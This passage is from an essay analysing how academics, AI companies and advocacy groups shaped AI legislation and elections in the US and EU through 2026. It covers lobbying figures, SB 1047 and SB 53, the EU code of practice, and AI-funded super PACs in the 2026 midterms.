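Hearings are the most public way to advise lawmakers. Committee staff choose the witnesses, often to support a position their boss already holds. In July 2023, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Less than two months later, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed that an independent body license the developers of powerful models. Russell had called for a regulator, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested licensing to the same subcommittee in May, so the senators could have got the idea from a professor, an executive or neither.

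Private briefings may matter more, even though they get less notice. A legislative aide who covers AI among other subjects might ask whether a draft definition accidentally covers ordinary software. A researcher who answers the same afternoon can change the wording before anyone outside the office sees it.

Some academics suggest text for a bill. Others join advisory groups, whose reports can carry a lot of authority. But the officials who appoint such a group choose its members and the question it studies, and they don't have to follow its advice.

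Federal agencies also ask for written comments on proposed rules and when gathering information. Anyone can respond, and an agency making a rule must consider the comments it gets. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. They removed mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, then used AI models to extract and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

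In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses and about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. Both cited their own work, but 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not using public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

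Companies may have better ways to reach regulators. Tran and colleagues point to companies' advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. For testimony, they cite Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024. A well-referenced comment also may not persuade anyone. Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effects, partly because many of the proposals never led to a rule.

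### What companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The same amount would pay for about 13 median National Science Foundation research grants for a year. The second-quarter spending brought Anthropic's total for the first half of the year to more than $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025.

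Anthropic still spends much less on lobbying than the older technology companies. The advocacy group Issue One, in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), reported higher second-quarter totals for Google and Microsoft than Axios did, probably because it counted different filings.

| Company | Second quarter of 2026, Axios | Second quarter of 2026, Issue One |
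|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $3.57 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | Not given | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending by the newer companies has risen all year. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined third-quarter spending of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies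 add up to only $4.4 million. The 23% increase is therefore usable, but the $7.5 million should not be compared with Issue One's figures. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Technology companies do not spend all of their lobbying money on AI safety. Meta's lobbyists also worked on privacy and children's safety online, and Anthropic's on export controls and government contracts. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts spending on AI lobbying at a record $130 million for 2025. Federal filings leave out what companies spend on lobbying state legislatures, where most of the binding American rules on AI have come from.

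The companies spend their lobbying money mainly on people. Issue One counted a combined 324 lobbyists paid for by Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter. Congress has 535 members, so the companies have enough lobbyists to revisit an office whenever a draft changes, while an academic usually learns about the change later, if at all.

Lobbyists can also give lawmakers finished bill text. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already under discussion and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Even if a draft bill is flawed, an aide can edit it in a day, while turning an academic paper into enforceable definitions may take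 weeks.

Companies also know things nobody else does, such as how long a safety test takes or how many of their models a threshold would cover. When they call a rule unworkable, they may be telling the truth, but a professor without access to their records can't check.

### What policy experts said about company influence

Interviews can reveal influence that spending records miss. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. They interviewed one current and one former congressional staffer, five people from universities and research organizations, six from American civil society, and four from European and British think tanks. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took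 part. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

Wei and colleagues showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Method | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
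| Officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

Most of the experts thought industry had a lot of influence on American AI policy but had not yet captured it. They worried more about weak rules or none than about large companies using strict rules to keep out smaller competitors, a danger often mentioned in public debate.

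Companies can influence how lawmakers define the problem. They told officials that regulation would help China win an arms race, and published voluntary safety policies that could become the model for later laws. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they have the data and their opponents don't. The staffer also thought that adding technical experts to congressional offices made the most extreme regulation less likely. This would be good if the regulation was badly designed, but it also means that technically trained advisers don't necessarily push for stricter rules.

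The counts show what these experts considered important, not how often each method worked. Seventeen interviews are a small sample, partly chosen through the researchers' own contacts, and the experts were responding to a list they were given. The interviews also predate most of the recent growth in lobbying. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study, addresses the same question and proposes binding rules for contact between government and industry, a remedy borrowed from campaigns against tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil companies. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for outside experts.

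### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized nine closed-door forums to teach senators about AI. More than 20 guests attended the first, on 13 September. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, as well as Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Other guests included union leaders, civil rights advocates and the head of the film industry's trade association. Deborah Raji, a doctoral student at Berkeley who studies how to audit AI systems, was one of the few guests from a university.

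An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that Schumer's former top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first forum. The second was presumably Gates, its co-founder. The connection may be a coincidence, since any organizer would have wanted Gates, but it helps explain why people distrust meetings they can't observe.

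Academics had a larger part in the later forums. In October, Max Tegmark of MIT attended the second with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr. In December, Russell and Bengio attended a forum on catastrophic risks with Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor who thinks fears of such risks are exaggerated.

The forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024, in which Schumer and three other senators called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense. They left regulation mostly to the Senate's committees. Academics took part in the forums, but it is hard to find anything in federal law that resulted.

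### SB 1047 and its veto

California offers a better test of academic influence because its legislature passed bills. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered new models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

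Three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, were the bill's official sponsors. Nonprofits therefore deserve at least part of any credit for the original proposal.

Professors argued publicly on both sides. Russell, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote a joint letter calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for the ImageNet dataset, wrote in Fortune that the bill would harm open-source software and academic research. Li had co-founded World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill. World Labs was also one of the companies missing from the 2024 policy paper that Casper and colleagues criticized. Ng also opposed the bill, and researchers at the University of California and Caltech signed letters against it.

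OpenAI, Meta and several trade associations opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes instead. In August 2024, Wiener accepted several of them, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused any harm. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill, including some whose employers opposed it.

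The legislature passed SB 1047 by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by cost and size even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. Li's main objections had been different, and Newsom's reasoning was closer to Ng and several companies' argument that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The wording of the veto is therefore weak evidence that any particular professor influenced him, and he also had political and economic reasons to avoid a fight with California's richest industry.

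Both sides could cite eminent computer scientists, so Newsom could veto the bill without appearing to reject science. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li and two other experts would help the state design a better approach.

### The California report and SB 53

Li led the new working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report did not endorse any bill. It argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose more about their models and outsiders could check those disclosures.

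Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which at first covered whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added disclosure rules based partly on its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

| Subject | The working group's recommendation | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
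| Safety practices | Companies should disclose them | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
| Training data | Companies should disclose how they acquire it | No requirement, though a separate 2024 law covers some of this |
| Outside assessment | Third parties should assess risks, with legal protection for researchers who test models | Large developers disclose how far they use outside evaluators, with no required audit and no such protection |
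| Whistleblowers | Protection, possibly extending to contractors | Protection mainly for employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Incidents | A reporting system | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Who is covered | Computing power should not be the only criterion | A computing threshold, plus revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties |

The law's opening section credits the working group by name with recommending sound principles for AI policy. Few academics have such good evidence that they influenced a law, and the timing of the July amendments adds to it. But the evidence is stronger for the group as a whole than for its academic members, because Cuéllar ran a think tank and Newsom had asked for the report.

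Some of the ideas also came from companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before California required them, and 16 companies had promised to do so at an international summit in May 2024. One of Wei and colleagues' experts had worried that voluntary policies would set the agenda for regulation, and SB 53 did largely turn existing promises into legal duties. This was useful because a company can abandon a promise more easily than it can ignore a law. But SB 53 did much less than SB 1047's supporters had wanted, since it has no general duty of care or shutdown requirement.

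The most important loss was outside verification. Wiener's July version would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but the legislature removed this requirement in September. Technology companies had fought mandatory audits in other bills as too burdensome, and trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 53. Their opposition is the most likely reason for the deletion, although general opposition is weaker evidence than a letter asking for that specific change would be. The working group had recommended outside assessment in principle without insisting on annual audits, which may have made the requirement easier to drop.

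OpenAI's main request, which it made to Newsom in August 2025, was for California to treat companies as complying with its rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law, SB 53, only partly grants this request by letting the state accept some federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. Anthropic endorsed the bill after the legislature had removed its audit requirement.

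### Europe's code of practice

In Europe, independent experts drafted rules for AI companies. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed 13 experts, most of them academics, to chair the groups drafting the code. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, co-chaired the one on transparency and copyright. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations registered to take part.

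The chairs published three drafts, took comments on each and released the final code in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign, but those that do can use the code to show they are obeying the AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law.

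Companies had better access to the chairs than most other participants did. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, found that companies making the models had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups could submit written comments, but in the large online meetings they were mostly limited to posting questions and voting for each other's. The imbalance already existed in 2023, when industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the Commission, according to one of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees.

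The successive drafts are better evidence that companies weakened the code than the separate workshops are, because the chairs needed to know how companies test their models. The first draft required every developer of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but by the third draft this was optional. Companies welcomed a shorter list of compulsory risks. Perhaps some safety researchers did too, since they wanted to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which all stayed on the list.

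The final code also calls for independent evaluators to test companies' most powerful models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. California's legislature had dropped its audit requirement. European academics may have done better because they wrote the text themselves, while the Californians advised legislators, who could choose what to use. But the EU had already passed a binding law, so European companies were arguing about how to comply, not whether to.

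### The failed attempts to override state laws

Companies that lose a lobbying fight in a state can ask Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted federal rules to replace differing state ones, though not all of them publicly backed this provision.

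The Senate removed the measure on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans had been divided over it for weeks. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to keep her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators had objected. Child safety groups and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon also campaigned against it.

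Academics had a small part in this. Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology was among more than 100 organizations that signed a letter against the measure, and individual researchers spoke out. But mostly officials defending their own powers and groups backed by voters changed senators' minds. An academic who could tell an attorney general exactly which child safety laws would become unenforceable was probably more useful in that fight than one who could explain how people might lose control of AI.

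Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' broadband funding at risk. The order could not cancel any state's law by itself.

In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, revived preemption in a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI in return. By December, the leading bills no longer included preemption.

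### Federal bills in December 2026

Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills this session, according to a count cited by the Project On Government Oversight. As of mid-September, 11 had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, and on 29 September the leading companies' executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

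Three major AI proposals were before Congress at the start of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
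| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Rep. Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for what models do unintentionally |

The evidence of influence on these bills is stronger for nonprofits than for academics. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards, independent evaluations and protection for state laws. The December proposals mostly match those requests. But AI incidents that summer had already made the same ideas popular, so even the nonprofits can't be sure their letter was the reason.

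Academic work may have contributed indirectly, because professors had argued for independent evaluation and government access to models long before 2026. But nonprofits had too, and several companies had supported some version of it, so the academics' contribution is hard to separate from theirs. SB 53, by contrast, names the experts its authors relied on.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which is part of what Congress is still debating. California's legislature had removed a similar requirement 15 months earlier. This suggests that an academic proposal can fail for lack of political support and become acceptable soon afterward, even if the evidence for it has not changed.

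### Choosing a route

Testimony suits senior researchers who can explain a subject plainly and whose jobs are secure. A less prominent researcher may do better with staff briefings, because an aide on a deadline cares more about getting a quick answer than about how well known the researcher is. The researcher doesn't need an invitation to send a one-page summary to the staff of a committee working on the subject.

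Written comments are a good choice for a doctoral student or a small group with one strong finding. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Researchers should attach their results to a specific change in the proposed rule, since an official may not know what to do with a literature review. They should also cite other people's work, because a comment that relies on its author's own papers looks more like promotion than advice. Over half of the self-citations that Tran and colleagues found came from 38 commenters, nine of them universities.

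Drafting legislation requires knowledge of both the technology and the law, so a computer scientist should usually work with a law professor. Advisory groups need experienced people with months to spare and enough standing to publish a dissent. A researcher who wants to learn the process from the inside can take a year-long fellowship in a congressional office, but should ask who pays for it, because companies fund some technical positions in government.

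American universities can usually do a limited amount of lobbying, but many academics believe they can't and so avoid advising lawmakers. Tax rules generally don't treat nonpartisan analysis, or technical advice that a committee has requested in writing, as lobbying. Federal research grants can't pay for lobbying, however, and public universities may have stricter rules. A university's government relations office can normally settle the question in a short conversation.

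Researchers should disclose their company ties in every document they write for lawmakers. They also need to follow a bill for longer than academics usually do. SB 53 lost its audit requirement two months after Wiener added it, in the last weeks of the session, when most professors had probably stopped watching.

### Recognizing token consultation

Officials sometimes ask for advice after they have made up their minds. Before agreeing to help, a researcher can ask which decisions are still open and who will make them. If the text is already final, or the deadline is a few days away, the officials may only want to say that they consulted experts.

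A mention in the final document doesn't prove that anyone used the advice. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments partly to protect their rules in court. Some comments will have supported the existing wording and others will have been wrong, so not all of those cases were token consultation. A better sign of good faith is a specific reason for rejecting a suggestion, which the researcher can then answer.

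Unequal access to officials is another warning sign. An official who meets companies privately and everyone else in a large webinar will hear much more from the companies, even if both groups have the same page limit for written comments. Academics can ask for a separate meeting too, or ask the officials to publish a list of whom they met.

The most reliable way for a research group to check whether lawmakers are using its advice is to keep a dated copy and compare it with each later draft of the legislation. If officials have consulted the group three or four times and nothing specific has changed, the group should consider working with a different committee, a state legislature or an attorney general.

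## Facing company money in elections

Lobbyists have to work with whichever legislators voters elect, so some AI companies, executives and investors also tried to influence elections. The November 2026 general election was their first as major spenders. The groups that wanted light regulation lost their most competitive races and spent less than those that wanted more regulation, but neither fact shows that safety researchers' arguments changed anyone's vote.

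### Who was spending

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants federal preemption of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 as a $100 million fund, according to Fortune (2025). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through one arm, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission.

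The network followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favor unwelcome rules, and rewarding allies in both parties. Such a fund may need to attack only a few candidates, because other legislators will see what happened to them.

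Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded the Public First network in response. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. In June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other three-quarters came from donors who are mostly unnamed. Anthropic, the network's largest known backer, has since increased its total to $40 million.

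Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. The condition may make little difference, since a group that can pay its staff with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donations on candidates. Public First also announced a $15 million project in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

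Two smaller super PACs tried to make the industry's money a liability for the candidates who benefited from it. Guardrails Alliance started in June with $5 million from technology workers, unions and progressive groups. Its sister nonprofit later warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Tomorrow Together, led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million in spending in October.

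### Why the totals differ

By 6 November, pro-industry super PACs had spent $27.9 million and those favoring regulation had spent $44.4 million, a total of $72.3 million. Gage took these figures from a tracker run by the news site Transformer. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from another tracker run by the writer Molly White.

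Much larger figures usually measure donations instead of spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations, including gifts to nonprofits, from AI companies (Anthropic among them), executives and investors. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). But in August, White's tracker put the total raised by all AI-focused PACs, on both sides, at $107 million (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026). Leading the Future's total therefore probably included pledges or money held outside its super PACs.

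Transfers between committees can inflate the totals too. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so adding up the three committees' receipts counts $20 million twice. Reporting delays can make donation totals too low. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page of White's tracker, lists $23.3 million in spending by the network's super PACs but only $12.9 million in donations, probably because committees must report election spending within a day or two and donations much later. Federal figures also leave out spending on state races.

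The $27.9 million figure for the industry's side looks too low. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million by mid-October, almost three weeks before the election. If the industry's side accounts for the entire $6.7 million gap between the two trackers' totals, it spent about $34.6 million, still less than its opponents.

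These November figures are provisional because committees had until 3 December to report on the weeks around the election, and those reports can add late spending or correct earlier filings. They would have to add more than $16 million to the industry's side alone to reverse the order in Transformer's figures.

The comparison suggests that company money did not overwhelm its critics, but those critics also had company money, and academics supplied very little of the $44.4 million.

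### New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember who had worked for the software company Palantir. Bores wrote the state's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where the party's nominee almost always wins.

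Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. One early ad claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm spent $13.2 million supporting him, by Citation Needed's count, while Stan puts the network's spending at about $15 million. Guardrails Alliance spent another $250,000 on two videos about the billionaires who wanted him to lose.

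Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, in June. The industry's donors had paid over $8 million to help defeat Bores, who was Leading the Future's main target. But Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law and had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Public First did no better, since it spent more and its candidate lost. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom he had once worked (Fortune, 2026). According to KERA News (2026), the heavy advertising seems mainly to have made Bores better known in a crowded race. Nobody can tell how he would have done if both networks had stayed out.

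The attack may have been aimed more at other politicians than at Manhattan's voters. A state legislator who watched the race might decide not to introduce an AI bill, and that decision would leave no record. So the $8 million could have been a good investment for the industry even though Lasher agreed with Bores. The three major AI bills before Congress in December suggest that the threat didn't work there, though that summer's AI incidents may have outweighed it.

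### The general election

After the primaries, the super PACs mostly avoided close races. According to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The midterms were therefore a fairly small test of how much AI money can affect close races.

Candidates backed by Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage counts. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to press reports, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal records. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The other two losing candidates were Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Buckhout's opponents ran an ad attacking her for the super PAC's support.

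| Group | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, competitive races | None | Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Public First, Democrats it supported | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | None listed |
| Public First, Republicans it supported | Ricketts | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |
| Guardrails Alliance, candidates it opposed | None | Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout, Gomez |
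| Tomorrow Together, candidates it opposed | None | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan |

The count of three depends on which races one includes. The industry's group, Leading the Future, had also backed Jay Feely, a Republican who lost a competitive district in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles. In Florida, though, it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by the safety network's Public First.

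Democrats won control of Congress in these elections, and candidates' party explains the results far better than AI money does. Public First supported candidates of both parties and wanted the same policy from all of them, but all four of its listed Democrats won and four of its five listed Republicans lost. If its support had been decisive, more of the Republicans should have won.

The 11 victories of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together came mostly against Republicans. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, so the 11 victories were over ten people. Husted lost his Ohio Senate seat to Sherrod Brown even though the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million for all its races, so it can hardly claim much credit for Husted's defeat. A swing from Republicans to Democrats can't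 explain the defeat of Gomez, a Democratic incumbent who faced a democratic socialist. Guardrails Alliance may have helped there, though Gomez could also have lost because his district wanted someone further left.

A high win rate is weak evidence of influence. Fairshake claimed victory in about 92% of its races, but White found that it had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's early record had the same weakness. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, who both won their primaries without a run-off (Transformer, *What the first AI elections tell us*).

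Spending on candidates in safe seats can still be worthwhile, because the winners stay in Congress for a long time and may remember who helped them. Even if Leading the Future lost every close race, it may have gained access to the people who will write the next AI bill. How those members vote on federal preemption will be better evidence of the group's influence than how many of its candidates won.

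### Did voters hear an argument about AI?

Many of the AI super PACs' ads were not about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas another ad promoted Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the pro-Gober ad never mentioned AI, and that groups on both sides had bland names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC. If voters never hear the arguments about AI, an election can't show whether they agree with them.

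Candidates talked about AI more openly than the super PACs did. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic ads about technology companies in 136 federal and gubernatorial races and cited estimates that the ads cost about $60 million, nearly as much as all the AI super PACs spent. It had found only two ads mentioning "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running such ads, which is a reason for caution about its claim that the ads win elections. The ads' most common themes were the cost of living and political corruption, which are rather far from what most academic safety groups study.

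At least one winning candidate used an argument that safety researchers would recognize. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on systems that improve themselves, describing the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, lost despite about $1 million from a pro-AI group. This suggests that a candidate can now take such a position and still win. It doesn't show that the position helped El-Sayed, since voters were most concerned about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue in NBC's exit poll, as Knox (2026) reported in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues*.

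### Data centers on the ballot

Voters were much clearer about data centers. They decided 41 local measures in 10 states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and voted against the industry everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, placed financial and operating restrictions on companies seeking tax breaks, according to a report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

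These measures are better evidence of public opinion than the candidate races because people voted on the subject rather than on a party. But they aren't a random sample, since a town is more likely to hold a vote on data centers if residents are already angry about one. The result of 40 out of 41 therefore overstates opposition in the country as a whole.

None of this was a vote on AI safety, and a company that one town turns away can build elsewhere. If enough places refuse, a shortage of computing power might slow AI development, which some safety researchers would welcome. But academics who want laws requiring companies to report incidents or let outsiders examine their models still have to persuade a legislature.

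### OpenAI's staff and the $25 million

Company employees had a more direct effect on the industry's election money than anyone at a university did. Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. At the end of September, news broke that he had dropped the second gift after criticism from OpenAI staff. Some reports call this "pulling" a donation, which wrongly suggests that the network returned his first $25 million.

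Elite AI researchers have unusual power over their employers, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). They are scarce, rivals want to hire them, and companies let them argue in public. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation toward supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributed its policy to what it was seeing in its own technology.

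Brockman's decision is among the best evidence of influence in the campaign, because it involved a specific sum and came after the protest. Other pressures were building too. By then AI had become a political liability, and Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. A representative of the investor Ron Conway, another early donor, said Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin also credit their own publication's reporting with helping to start the staff backlash.

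The staff's freedom has limits. On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took the firings as a signal of how much dissent the company would tolerate, though OpenAI described the matter as a breach of trust.

Employees also donated. Citation Needed lists nearly $3.2 million from people at Anthropic to Public First's super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900. Jan Leike, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, gave $400,000. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street also funded Dream NYC, an ally of Public First.

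Technology company employees can give money, threaten to leave and describe models that the public hasn't seen. Professors usually can't do any of these, although some of them trained the employees who can. If a researcher's views on safety formed in a Berkeley or Toronto laboratory, the university may deserve some indirect credit for the political donations that person later made from a company salary, although campaign records can't show that connection.

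### Where the academics were

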